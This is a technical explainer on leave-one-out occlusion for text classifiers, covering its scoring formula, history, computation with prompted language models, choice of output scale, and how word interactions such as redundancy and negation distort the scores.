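# Leave-one-out occlusion for explaining text classifiers

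## What a leave-one-out score says about a word

Leave-one-out occlusion is a method for explaining why a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, put a particular text where it did. The method removes one word, runs the classifier on the remaining text, and records how much the output changes. It then restores the word and repeats this with the next one. Each word gets a score, which people usually display as a colour over the text. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or looking inside it, so it works on any classifier that returns a number for a text.

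### The classifier and its output

A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens, the units into which the software cuts a text, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as positive and negative for a film review or several dozen kinds of accident for an injury report. The designer chooses what counts as a token. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) describes options ranging from single characters through pieces of words to whole words and beyond, and notes that smaller units let a model use what words with a common root or similar spelling share. Most current models use pieces of words, so a rare adjective may be two or three tokens, and whoever computes the scores has to decide whether to remove single pieces or the whole word. In the examples below, each token is a word.

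A neural classifier first computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds of the first class, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. Going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.91 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does going from 0.99 to 0.999, although the second step adds less than 0.01 to the probability. Because of this flattening near 0 and 1, called saturation, a word can shift the logits of a very confident classifier a good deal and hardly change the probability.

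Two kinds of language model do much of today's text classification, and they produce these numbers differently. A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides. To make it a classifier, developers add a small output layer that computes class logits, then train the result on labelled texts. A decoder language model, the type behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. It can take an output layer too, but people often give it the text in a prompt and ask for a label. The classifier's output is then the probability of each label as the continuation, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Some providers return only the label, so users can't calculate a change in score and can see only whether removing a word changes the label.

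### The score and the question it answers

Write x for the full text and f(x) for the output for one chosen class, normally the class that the classifier picked. The leave-one-out score of token i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i).

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) defines a word's leave-one-out score as the drop in the classifier's confidence in a class when the word is removed. The score is positive if the word supported the class and negative if removing the word made the classifier more confident.

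One example is a line from a film review that describes an actor as "talented and terribly charismatic". The classifier is a recurrent neural network, and the class is "positive". Removing "talented" should lower the probability of this class, which would give the word a positive score. "Terribly", however, gets a negative score because removing it raises the probability, even though most readers would take the word as an intensifier here, and so as part of the praise.

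A leave-one-out score measures only how much the output depends on one token while every other token stays. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that one.

A leave-one-out score measures a word's effect given the rest of the text, so interactions between words can distort it. On its own, "not" would give a classifier almost no information about sentiment. But removing it from the review "not a bad film" leaves "a bad film", so with a competent classifier, "not" should get a large positive score for the positive class. If the value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set S are present, the leave-one-out score of token i is v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except i). The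 token's effect alone is v(only i) − v(no tokens), which can differ in size and even in sign.

The score is also local, meaning that it describes the classifier's behaviour on one input, while a global explanation describes its behaviour in general. A negative score for "terribly" in one review is no evidence that the network treats the word this way everywhere. Finding that out requires looking at many texts. Wallace and colleagues tested "terribly" in 66 texts, which they made by taking positive reviews that contained "great", replacing it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. They ranked the words in each text from the most negative score to the most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68, so it was usually the most negative word or close to it.

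The formula also does not use the true label. If f is the probability of the predicted class, the same subtraction produces the scores for correct and incorrect predictions, and the scores look no different.

Whether the negative score for "terribly" is an error depends on whether we judge the explanation by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier does, whether or not people find it convincing, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider important. Wallace and colleagues count the score as a failure because it disregards the word's meaning in context. They prefer a variant that replaces the classifier's confidence with the share of similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. Under this variant the average rank of "terribly" rises to 7.9, which makes the explanation more plausible. But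 if the network does lose confidence when "terribly" appears, as the 66 texts suggest, then the negative score is the faithful one and the fault lies in the network. This is less certain because a text with a word missing may be unfamiliar to the classifier. Wallace and colleagues also argue that a network's confidence is a poor gauge of its uncertainty, since networks can be highly confident about meaningless snippets of text. That is a reason to explain an output other than confidence, but agreement with human readers cannot show which output to choose.

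### Where the method comes from

Before the idea was used on text, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed a version for tables of data in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). They treated one attribute of a case, such as a patient's age, as unknown by averaging the model's predictions over the attribute's possible values, weighted by how common each value is. They then compared this average with the original prediction, either as a difference of probabilities or on a logarithmic scale, such as log-odds.

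The word "occlusion" comes from work on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, this probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but a nearby ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Another example shows why it is worth measuring the final output directly. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer of the network responded to the lettering on the car, yet covering the wheel affected the classification most.

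Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language, and later papers on text usually cite them for leave-one-out. They erased whole words, single dimensions of the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network), and single hidden units. Unlike a_i, their measure uses the correct label instead of the predicted one, and it takes the relative change in that label's log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability. To rank words, they averaged this change over all the test examples that contained the word.

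Li and colleagues used the averages to compare three networks trained on film reviews. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate network, which processes a sentence in both directions, 32 in a similar network that runs in one direction only, and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. They conclude that the first network is the most sensitive to words that indicate sentiment, and suggest that its internal gates are responsible. They may be right, but the measure exaggerates the gap. It divides the change in log-likelihood by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when a network is confident. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 therefore counts about fifty times as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.21, although the probability shrinks by nearly the same factor in both. Some of the difference between 104 and 3.3 could come only from how confident each network was.

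Li and colleagues measured against the correct label, so their negative scores identify words that pushed the network towards a mistake, which negative scores for the predicted class do not. The most negative score in their list is −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which annotators had labelled negative. Removing the word reduced the network's loss on the sentence by nine tenths. "Skip" raised the loss similarly in a favourable review that urges readers to skip work to see the film. They found several recurring causes of such errors, including irony, concessions, and sentiment words that merely describe the plot.

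### Its place among removal-based explanations

By 2020, Covert and colleagues had catalogued 26 related methods as "removal-based explanations". Three choices define each method: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it observes, and how it condenses the results into an explanation. These choices are independent, so two methods with different names and separate literatures may differ in only one of them, as a few rows from the catalogue show.

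| Method | Removal | Behaviour observed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set the feature to zero | Prediction | Remove each feature singly |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | Average over likely values, given the other features | Prediction | Remove each feature singly |
| CXPlain | Set the feature to zero | Loss against the true label | Remove each feature singly |
| LIME, for images | Insert a default value | Prediction | Fit an additive model |
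| SHAP | Average over likely values | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over values from the whole dataset | Loss over the whole dataset | Remove each feature singly |

The Shapley value in the fifth row is a feature's marginal effect averaged over all orders of adding the features. By these criteria, Li and colleagues' erasure of words is closer to CXPlain than to Occlusion, because it depends on the true label. The entry "set the feature to zero" reflects the method's background in images. Text offers more options for the removal column, because one can also delete a word and give the classifier a shorter text, which isn't possible with the pixels of a photograph.

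Leave-one-covariate-out, a method with a similar name, trains a new model without a feature and compares it with the original over a whole dataset to measure how useful that feature is for learning the task. Leave-one-out occlusion examines a single trained model's output on one text.

The "remove each feature singly" group stands out for how few model evaluations it needs. A text of n tokens has 2^n subsets, and an exact Shapley value requires the model's output on all of them. Leave-one-out needs the output only on the full text and n shortened ones. In the terms of cooperative game theory, which Covert and colleagues use to compare the methods, it puts all its weight on one marginal contribution per token, the one made when the token is added to all the others. As a result, the scores need not sum to any particular value, which readers of coloured texts often miss. They therefore cannot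 be treated as shares of the prediction, as Shapley values can, because Shapley values sum to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the empty one.

### A recent use

The plain version of the method is still used. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, describe a safety assistant for highway construction that, among other things, assigns standard injury codes to written accident reports. They trained small neural networks on a US database of more than 100,000 severe injuries. One network chooses among 49 codes for the type of event, and others choose codes for the source of the injury, its nature and the part of the body. To show which words affected the choice of code, the software deletes each word in turn, runs the shortened report through the networks again, and subtracts the new probability of the top code from the old one. It then highlights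 the most important words, with one colour for each kind of code.

Smetana and colleagues interpret positive and negative scores in the standard way and take a score near zero to mean that the prediction did not depend on the word. This last interpretation is too strong, because two words can both score near zero when either one alone would be enough for the code. The paper presents the scores as an exploratory aid, which seems appropriate.

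Leave-one-out scores do not show whether a prediction is correct, as another result from the same study illustrates. One of the researchers labelled 100 reports of fatal accidents by hand and found no amputations, but the network trained to detect amputations flagged 39 of the reports. Leave-one-out scores for those 39 reports would pick out the words that produced the false alarm, and the display would look the same as for a correct prediction. A safety officer might notice that the highlighted words had nothing to do with an amputation, but would have to learn that from the report.

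## How to compute the scores, step by step

A made-up classifier that responds to only two words is enough to show the procedure. It rates film reviews and computes the log-odds of the positive class as

log-odds = 0.2 + 2.5[great] − 1.5[dull],

where a bracket equals 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. A review with both words gets log-odds of 1.2, which is a probability of 0.769. These are the steps for explaining that output:

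1. Fix the class to explain. Here it is "positive", the class that the classifier picked.
2. Choose the units to remove. Here they are single words, and all except "great" and "dull" will score zero.
3. Run the classifier on the full text and record the output for the class: 0.769.
4. Remove one unit, run the classifier on the rest, record the output for the same class, and put the unit back. Do this for every unit. Without "great" the log-odds are −1.3 and the probability is 0.214. Without "dull" they are 2.7 and 0.937.
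5. Subtract each of these outputs from the output on the full text. Before rounding, this gives +0.554 for "great" and −0.169 for "dull".
6. Rank the units by score.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, use this procedure for business software whose developers can query a classifier but can't inspect its internals. If two words tie for first place, they choose the one further left, so that equal scores always produce the same ranking. They delete the word in step 4, as in the example, but a mask symbol or a substitute word could replace it instead.

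Step 3 is worth doing twice, because the outputs of hosted language models can vary from call to call. If the full text gets 0.769 the first time and 0.761 the second, an occlusion score of 0.005 is indistinguishable from noise. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, got identical outputs from repeated calls to models on a local machine.

### Which class, and whether to keep the sign

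In step 4, the class has to stay the same even when the shortened text gets a different label. An easy mistake is to record the classifier's confidence, which is the probability of the top class. In the example, removing "great" changes the top class to "negative" and raises the confidence from 0.769 to 0.786. "Great" would then get a score of −0.017 and look irrelevant, even though removing it changes the label.

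For a new text, the predicted class is usually the only sensible choice, because nobody knows the true class yet. Developers looking for the causes of errors may prefer the true class, as Li and colleagues did. One can also pick a class that the classifier did not predict, for instance to see which words in an injury report supported "fracture" when the network predicted "burn".

The ranking depends on whether the scores keep their signs. "Dull" comes last when the words are sorted by signed score, below all the words that have no effect, but second when they are sorted by absolute value. The signed order is better for listing reasons for the decision, and the absolute order for listing the words that the classifier responds to. A coloured display can show both, with colour for the sign and depth of colour for the size. Wallace and colleagues divide each score by the sentence's total before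 colouring it, which makes long and short texts look alike but can also produce strong colours in a text where no word changes the output much.

### What counts as one unit

The model processes pieces of words, but scores for those pieces can be hard to interpret. If a tokenizer cuts "unfaithful" into "un" and "faithful", the score for "un" measures the effect of replacing the word with its opposite. Delaunay scored the same inputs by word and by word piece, using a small language model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. He then checked how far the top-ranked units accounted for the model's output. The two versions came within 0.03 of each other for every explanation method he compared. This suggests that scoring whole words loses little, and the scores are easier to read and need fewer model calls.

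The method needs a definition of "word". In one of Delaunay's emergency-room notes, the second-highest leave-one-out score belongs to "40", half of the blood pressure reading "68/40". Splitting the text only at spaces would keep the reading whole, but it would also leave punctuation attached to words, and punctuation can affect the output. Li and colleagues found that an exclamation mark was important to their two more accurate networks but not to the simplest one.

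Removing whole phrases makes sense where several words have one meaning together, as in "not bad", but someone has to decide beforehand which words belong together. Removing whole sentences is practical for long documents because there are fewer of them and the remaining text is usually grammatical. However, a high score for a thirty-word sentence doesn't show which words mattered.

Some researchers score tokens and add up the scores within each sentence, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does to compare token-level methods with sentence-level ones. This sum matches the score for deleting the whole sentence at once only to the extent that the effects of the separate deletions add up. The two can be close in practice. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model answer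 questions from documents, and the score for removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

If a word appears more than once in a text, you can delete its occurrences one at a time or all at once. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) looked for words that distinguish closely related dialects. They deleted one occurrence at a time and kept the largest difference for each word. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) adapted the method to infer the home region of people who write anonymous posts in German. They deleted all occurrences of a word at once.

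Suppose a post mentions Zürich twice, and one mention is enough for the classifier to choose Switzerland. Deleting either mention alone changes little, so the word scores near zero under the first rule but high under the second, which deletes both. Deleting every occurrence is the better way to measure how much a word contributes, and it takes less compute because M is then the number of distinct words. But it gives a single score to different uses of a word, such as "like" as a verb and as a preposition. Roemling and colleagues' posts average 11.5 tokens, so repeats must be rare and the choice of rule probably changed few of their results, though it could change many for a contract or a long review.

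### The scale of the output

When scores are measured in probabilities, "great" looks more than three times as influential as "dull". In log-odds, the scores are exactly +2.5 and −1.5, so the ratio is less than two. These scores match the coefficients in the formula because the classifier adds each word's coefficient to the log-odds.

The probability scores also depend on the rest of the text, while the log-odds scores in this example don't. In a review that contains "great" but not "dull", removing "great" lowers the probability from 0.937 to 0.550, so its score is 0.387 instead of the 0.554 it had in the original review. In log-odds, its score is 2.5 in both reviews. Removing both words from the original review lowers the probability by 0.219, although their separate scores sum to 0.386. In log-odds, both figures are 1.0.

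The distortion is worst when the probability is near 0 or 1. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, each of which would justify immediate treatment. Removing one might lower the log-odds from +4.5 to +2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same 1.7 drop in log-odds, starting from +0.85, would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30 and reverse the decision. Probability scores of 0.05 and 0.40 can therefore represent the same amount of evidence.

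Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so "great" multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 12 (e to the power 2.5), and "dull" divides them by about 4.5. Statisticians have long called such quantities the "weight of evidence". In *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, a 2023 paper on a simple probabilistic classifier, the weight of evidence compares the model's output with and without one variable, which makes it a leave-one-out score in log-odds. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a cough that doubles the odds of flu and so has a weight of log 2, which is about 0.30 in the base-10 logarithms used there and 0.69 in the natural logarithms used here. Scores from two programs are directly comparable only if both use the same base.

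Within one text, probabilities and log-odds give the same signed ranking, apart from ties due to rounding. Each score is the full-text output minus the output without the word, and log-odds increase with probability, so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on both scales. The choice of scale does affect the relative sizes of the scores, how scores compare across texts, and the ranking by absolute value. For example, suppose a text has a probability of 0.95, and removing one word lowers it to 0.90 while removing another raises it to 0.99. The first word has the larger effect in probability (0.05 against 0.04), but the second has the larger effect in log-odds (1.65 against 0.75).

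Log-odds have the opposite fault of magnifying differences at the extremes. Going from 0.9999 to 0.999999 adds 4.6, which rarely matters, and a probability that the software rounds to 1 has infinite log-odds. Delaunay clips probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to about ±9.2. Moving the clipping point up or down by a factor of ten barely changed the rankings, though he tested this on Shapley-type scores. With more than two classes, he takes the odds of the predicted class against all the others combined. Log-odds are the better default for most purposes, but the two probabilities should appear next to them, because a bank or hospital that acts on a threshold needs to know whether the output crossed it.

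Liu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, which only partly corrects saturation. It spreads out probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so the fall from 0.989 to 0.943 is only 0.048 on this scale.

März, Asgari and colleagues (2022), in *XPASC*, compare the probabilities of all classes before and after the removal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all classes of P ln(P/Q), where P is a class's probability on the full text and Q its probability on the shortened one. It detects changes in the other classes even when the predicted class's probability stays the same. If the probabilities of three classes go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ordinary score is zero and the divergence is 0.22. However, the divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that support a class from words that oppose it. It also has no upper limit,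 although März and colleagues state that it always lies between zero and one. With two classes, a fall in one class's probability from 0.99 to 0.2 gives a divergence of about 1.5.

| Scale | Score of "great" | Score of "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.554 | −0.169 |
| Log-probability | +1.28 | −0.20 |
| Log-odds | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Wallace and colleagues (2018) score words using nearest neighbours instead of the classifier's probabilities. They run all the training examples through the network and store each one's internal representation at several layers. For a new text, they find the 75 most similar examples at each layer. They call the share of these neighbours in the predicted class "conformity", and a word's score is the drop in conformity when that word is removed.

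On film reviews averaging 20 words, this variant highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 for ordinary confidence. The maps look cleaner, but they sometimes leave out too much. When a review praised a film in four different ways, removing any one of them hardly changed the neighbours, so no word got a notable score. The variant also requires the training data and access to the network's layers, so it loses the main practical advantage of leave-one-out.

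### Getting probabilities from a prompted model

With a prompted decoder model, the user has to compute class probabilities from the probabilities of the labels. Zhang and colleagues insert the text into a fixed prompt and choose a label word for each class. If "positive" has a probability of 0.60 as the next token and "negative" has 0.15, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a label has several tokens, the user needs a rule for combining their probabilities, such as adding the log-probabilities, and has to apply the same rule to every text. Only words of the text itself count as units, so the instructions in the prompt stay unchanged.

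The rescaling can hide a drop in both label probabilities. If removing a word reduces them to 0.04 and 0.01, the class probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the word scores zero even though neither label is now a likely continuation. Recording the sum of the label probabilities for each shortened text would reveal such cases.

Small changes to the prompt can affect a model's answer more than removing a word. When Delaunay shuffled the answer options, the smallest model in his study changed its answer on 11.1% of inputs. When he sent a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about the same text in one request, the yes/no answer changed on 11.7%. Larger models were often, but not always, steadier. Each leave-one-out request should therefore contain only one question, with the answer options always in the same order.

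Another approach is to have the model write its probabilities out as text. Delaunay tried both approaches with Gemma4-8B, a Google model, and measured calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities matched actual accuracy. On sentence pairs designed to mislead models through shared words, the average gap was 0.144 for token probabilities and 0.378 for written ones. On ordinary sentence pairs, the written ones did much better, at 0.045 against 0.286. Neither approach was better calibrated on both kinds of pairs, but leave-one-out depends more on whether the output reflects small changes in the model's confidence. A model that writes "0.9" whenever it is fairly sure will produce many scores of zero.

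Some services return no probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which is about identifying the model that wrote a text, listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among them at the time. Its workaround is to sample from the model repeatedly and use each answer's frequency as an estimate of its probability. This requires many calls for leave-one-out. Near a probability of 0.9, a hundred samples per text give a standard error of about 0.04 on the difference between two texts, which is larger than most words' effects. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,800 samples per text, or more than 180,000 calls for a review of a hundred words. If a label never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero and its log-odds are undefined.

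Sampling doesn't help if the service always returns its most probable label. For a confident prediction, usually no single removal changes that label, so every word scores zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* deals with text-only access by measuring how much the generated answer deteriorates. That works for a paragraph, which can get worse by degrees, but not for a one-word label, which either changes or stays the same.

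### Computing cost and long texts

The procedure takes M+1 model calls for M units, so a 100-word review needs 101. At the speeds Delaunay measured for Gemma4-8B, making these calls one after another would take about 7 seconds with token probabilities, 78 seconds with written probabilities, and 8 minutes if the model writes out its reasoning before each answer.

The shortened texts don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many of them as a batch. Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation or the bill from a provider that charges by the token. A longer text requires more calls, and each call processes more words, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the length. A text with ten times as many words takes about a hundred times as much computation.

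Liu and colleagues developed several shortcuts for long inputs. They worked on question answering, with sentences or paragraphs as the units and the log-probability of the model's original answer as the output.

The safest of these shortcuts reuses earlier computation. In a decoder model, the keys and values computed at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so when the user removes the fortieth sentence, those for the first thirty-nine are still valid. Averaged over all positions, this saves about half the work. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 times, and the scores stayed the same apart from tiny numerical errors. This shortcut doesn't work for BERT, where each position depends on the tokens on both sides.

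Searching from large units to small ones saves more. In a document of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, scoring every sentence takes 51 calls. Scoring the ten paragraphs first, then only the ten sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, takes 22 calls, half of them on a text a fifth as long. The resulting sentence scores describe the model's behaviour on those two paragraphs alone, not on the original document. If two paragraphs make the same point, the first stage can also miss both, because removing one leaves the other in place.

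A smaller model from the same family can also replace the large one. When Liu and colleagues used smaller Llama models to score the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, the sentence scores correlated with the large model's own at 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. Another option is to use the small model to shortlist sentences, then rescore those with the large model. A shortlist of ten sentences included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's own scores. Together, the shortcuts made the computation more than 300 times faster. They should carry over fairly directly to classification by prompt, which has the same components, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this. A classifier trained for a single task usually has no smaller version, so someone would have to train one first.

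Users with access to a network's internals can estimate the effects of all the removals with a single forward and backward pass. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each word's vector, and multiplying it by that vector gives a linear estimate of the effect of removing the word. In Wallace and colleagues' test of "terribly", this estimate ranked the word as even more negative than actual removal did, giving it an average rank of 1.1. The estimate can be far off when the output doesn't change linearly between the word's presence and its absence, as happens under saturation.

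Classifiers often cut off their input at a fixed length, which was 256 word pieces in Roemling and colleagues' models. Words beyond the limit score exactly zero, but removing an earlier word can pull some of them into the input. The earlier word's score then includes their effect. Cutting the text to the limit before step 2 prevents this.

### From single texts to a dataset

Averaging word scores over many texts shows how the classifier behaves overall, and the result depends on which scores are included. Roemling and colleagues discard posts the classifier got wrong and keep the five highest-scoring words of each remaining post. They drop words that made the top five for more than one class or in only one post. Then they average the remaining scores of each word and list the top 100 words for each region.

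The lists look convincing. They include "Matura", the Austrian word for a school-leaving certificate, and forms of "gucken", a northern and central German verb for looking. About 14% of the entries are place names or related words, which help the classifier but give no information about dialect.

The lists leave out misclassified posts. With five regions, the classifier was right only 48% of the time on development data, so at that rate more than half of the posts are excluded. Roemling and colleagues acknowledge that a forensic expert would need to look at the wrong predictions above all. Averaging only the top-five scores also favours words that matter rarely but strongly. A word that scores 0.6 in two posts and near zero in five hundred others gets an average of 0.6, and ranks above a word that scores 0.3 in every post. Li and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the texts that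 contain the word. An average of probability scores also gives most weight to texts near the decision boundary, where probabilities change most easily.

Xie and colleagues collected the top words from correct predictions and ranked them by TF-IDF instead of averaging their scores. TF-IDF is a standard weight that is high for words frequent in one group of texts and rare in the others. Three annotators judged the top 20 words for mainland and for Taiwanese Mandarin. They assigned 89% of the words only to the right variety, compared with 70% and 60% when Xie and colleagues applied TF-IDF to the texts without a classifier. For Sicilian, the share was only 45%, and the single annotator considered most of the other words good Italian as well.

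## What single deletions miss when words interact

For a text of n words, leave-one-out runs the classifier on only n + 1 of the 2^n versions that can be made by deleting words. If each word adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other words, these n + 1 outputs determine all the rest. If words interact, the scores can be close to zero for the words that decided the classification, or positive for a word that counts against the class.

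### Splitting the output into interaction terms

For any classifier, the value function v(S), the output with only the tokens in S present, equals a sum of terms, one for every group of tokens T that one can pick from S:

v(S) = Σ m(T), over all T inside S.

The term m(T) is the part of the output that depends on having all the tokens of T together and that smaller groups don't account for. Its value follows step by step, starting from the smallest groups:

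- m(∅) = v(∅) is the output with no tokens at all.
- m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅) is what token i adds on its own.
- m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅) is what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects.

The term for a larger group T is v(T) minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. This always gives exactly one set of terms, so the decomposition assumes nothing about how the classifier works. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses this decomposition to define interactions between a model's inputs. In the simplest cases, a pair's term is negative if the two tokens are redundant (either one alone is enough) and positive if they are synergistic (they work only together).

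The leave-one-out score takes one more step. The output on the full text is the sum of all the terms. The output without token i is the sum of the terms for groups that don't contain i. Subtracting the second from the first cancels every group without i and leaves

a_i = Σ m(T), over all T that contain i.

The score is therefore the sum of the token's own effect and every interaction in which it takes part. Leave-one-out returns only this total, without the separate terms. For any given word in a 20-word review, the sum has 524,288 terms, and large terms with opposite signs can cancel. The total also holds only when all the other words are present. Removing another word would drop every term that contains both words, which could change the score's size or sign.

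If words don't interact, single deletions miss nothing, because m({i}) is the only term left in the score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that for additive models, hiding one input at a time gives exactly the contributions in the model's formula. In their example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, changing x₁ has the same effect for every value of x₂.

Whether two words interact can depend on the scale of the output. In the made-up classifier from the previous section, "great" and "dull" don't interact in log-odds, but in probabilities their interaction term is 0.167, which comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. Other interactions are present on both scales.

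### When either word is enough

Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful". With the rest of the review unchanged, the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.10 with neither word, 0.95 with only one of them, and 0.97 with both. Removing either word alone lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95, so each word scores 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.87.

If we keep the rest of the review fixed and treat these two words as the only tokens, each word on its own adds 0.85. The pair's term is 0.97 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.10 = −0.83, because the second word adds almost nothing once the first is there. Each word's leave-one-out score is therefore 0.85 − 0.83 = 0.02. An irrelevant word also scores near zero, but because all its terms are small, and the two cases look the same in a coloured display.

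Extra evidence therefore lowers the scores of individual words. If the review contained "superb" but not "wonderful", "superb" would score 0.85. Adding "wonderful" makes the classifier slightly more confident but cuts the score of "superb" to 0.02. In a long text that repeats its point several times, every word can end up with a low score, which makes it look as if the classifier relied on no particular words.

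Measuring the scores in log-odds instead of probabilities reduces the problem only slightly. Either word alone adds 5.1 to the log-odds, but when both are present, deleting one lowers the log-odds by only 0.53. Saturation explains part of the gap between the scores and the joint effect in probabilities, but most of the redundancy is in the classifier itself.

With three such words, even deleting two at a time fails to reveal their effect. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with none of them and 0.95 with one, two or all three. Each word's own term is 0.85, each pair's term is −0.85, and the term for all three is +0.85. A word's score is the sum of the terms that include it, 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.85 = 0. Deleting any two words also leaves the probability at 0.95, because the third remains. The three-word term is positive even though the words are redundant, so the rule that a negative term means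 redundancy and a positive one means synergy holds only for pairs.

Leave-one-out scores are most dangerous when someone uses them to clear a classifier of suspicion. An auditor might want to know whether a program that screens job applications penalises women. One applicant's letter mentions maternity leave and a women's football club, and either would be enough for the program to mark her down. Deleting one phrase leaves the other in place, so both score near zero, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the program disregards them. Deleting every occurrence of a word solves the problem for repeated words, but it doesn't help here because the two phrases have no words in common.

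A leave-one-out score measures how necessary a word is, given the rest of the text. The score of 0.02 is correct in this sense, because "superb" and "wonderful" are each sufficient for the positive label, so neither is necessary while the other is present. The same problem arises in law when two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither person is held responsible under a test based on whether the house would have survived without that person's act. A low score therefore doesn't show that the classifier made no use of the word.

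Researchers described the problem years before Li and colleagues applied erasure to text. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method hides one attribute of a case at a time, so it has the same weakness. With Štrumbelj, they proposed a replacement in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009), which observes the classifier on every subset of the attributes. They obtained v(S) by retraining the classifier on only the attributes in S, which takes far more computation than deleting words from an input.

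*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows how hiding one value at a time can fail, using the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1 because the second value is 1, so the first appears irrelevant. The second appears irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves nothing to explain the result.

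They treat a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so v(∅) is 3/4. Knowing that either value is 1 raises this to 1. Each value's own term is therefore 1/4 and the pair's term is −1/4, so the two cancel in each score. They fix this by dividing each interaction equally among its members, which yields Shapley values.

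### "Not bad"

Negation causes a different error. In a review whose only opinion is "not bad", suppose the probability of the positive class is 0.80 with both words, 0.10 without "not", 0.40 without "bad", and 0.50 without either. Leave-one-out then gives "not" a score of 0.70 (0.80 − 0.10) and "bad" a score of 0.40 (0.80 − 0.40).

A display would colour "bad" as praise because its score is +0.40. That score is the sum of the word's effect on its own, −0.40, and the pair's interaction term, 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.80. A single number can't show that the word lowers the probability alone but raises it in combination. Using log-odds doesn't help in this case, since "bad" still scores +1.8.

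The positive score is faithful in that removing "bad" from this review does make the classifier less favourable. But it misleads readers who want to predict the classifier's behaviour in other contexts. If "not" is already gone, removing "bad" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect has the opposite sign.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier correctly rates as positive. Masking "never" turns the rating negative. Explanation methods that return one number per word, such as LIME and SHAP, give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise. The paper's own method, also called SPEX, instead reports a separate effect for the pair "never fails".

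LIME and SHAP run the classifier with many different combinations of words missing, so their scores don't depend on a single context as leave-one-out scores do. But they still give only one score per word, so they have to assign the combined effect of "never fails" to individual words.

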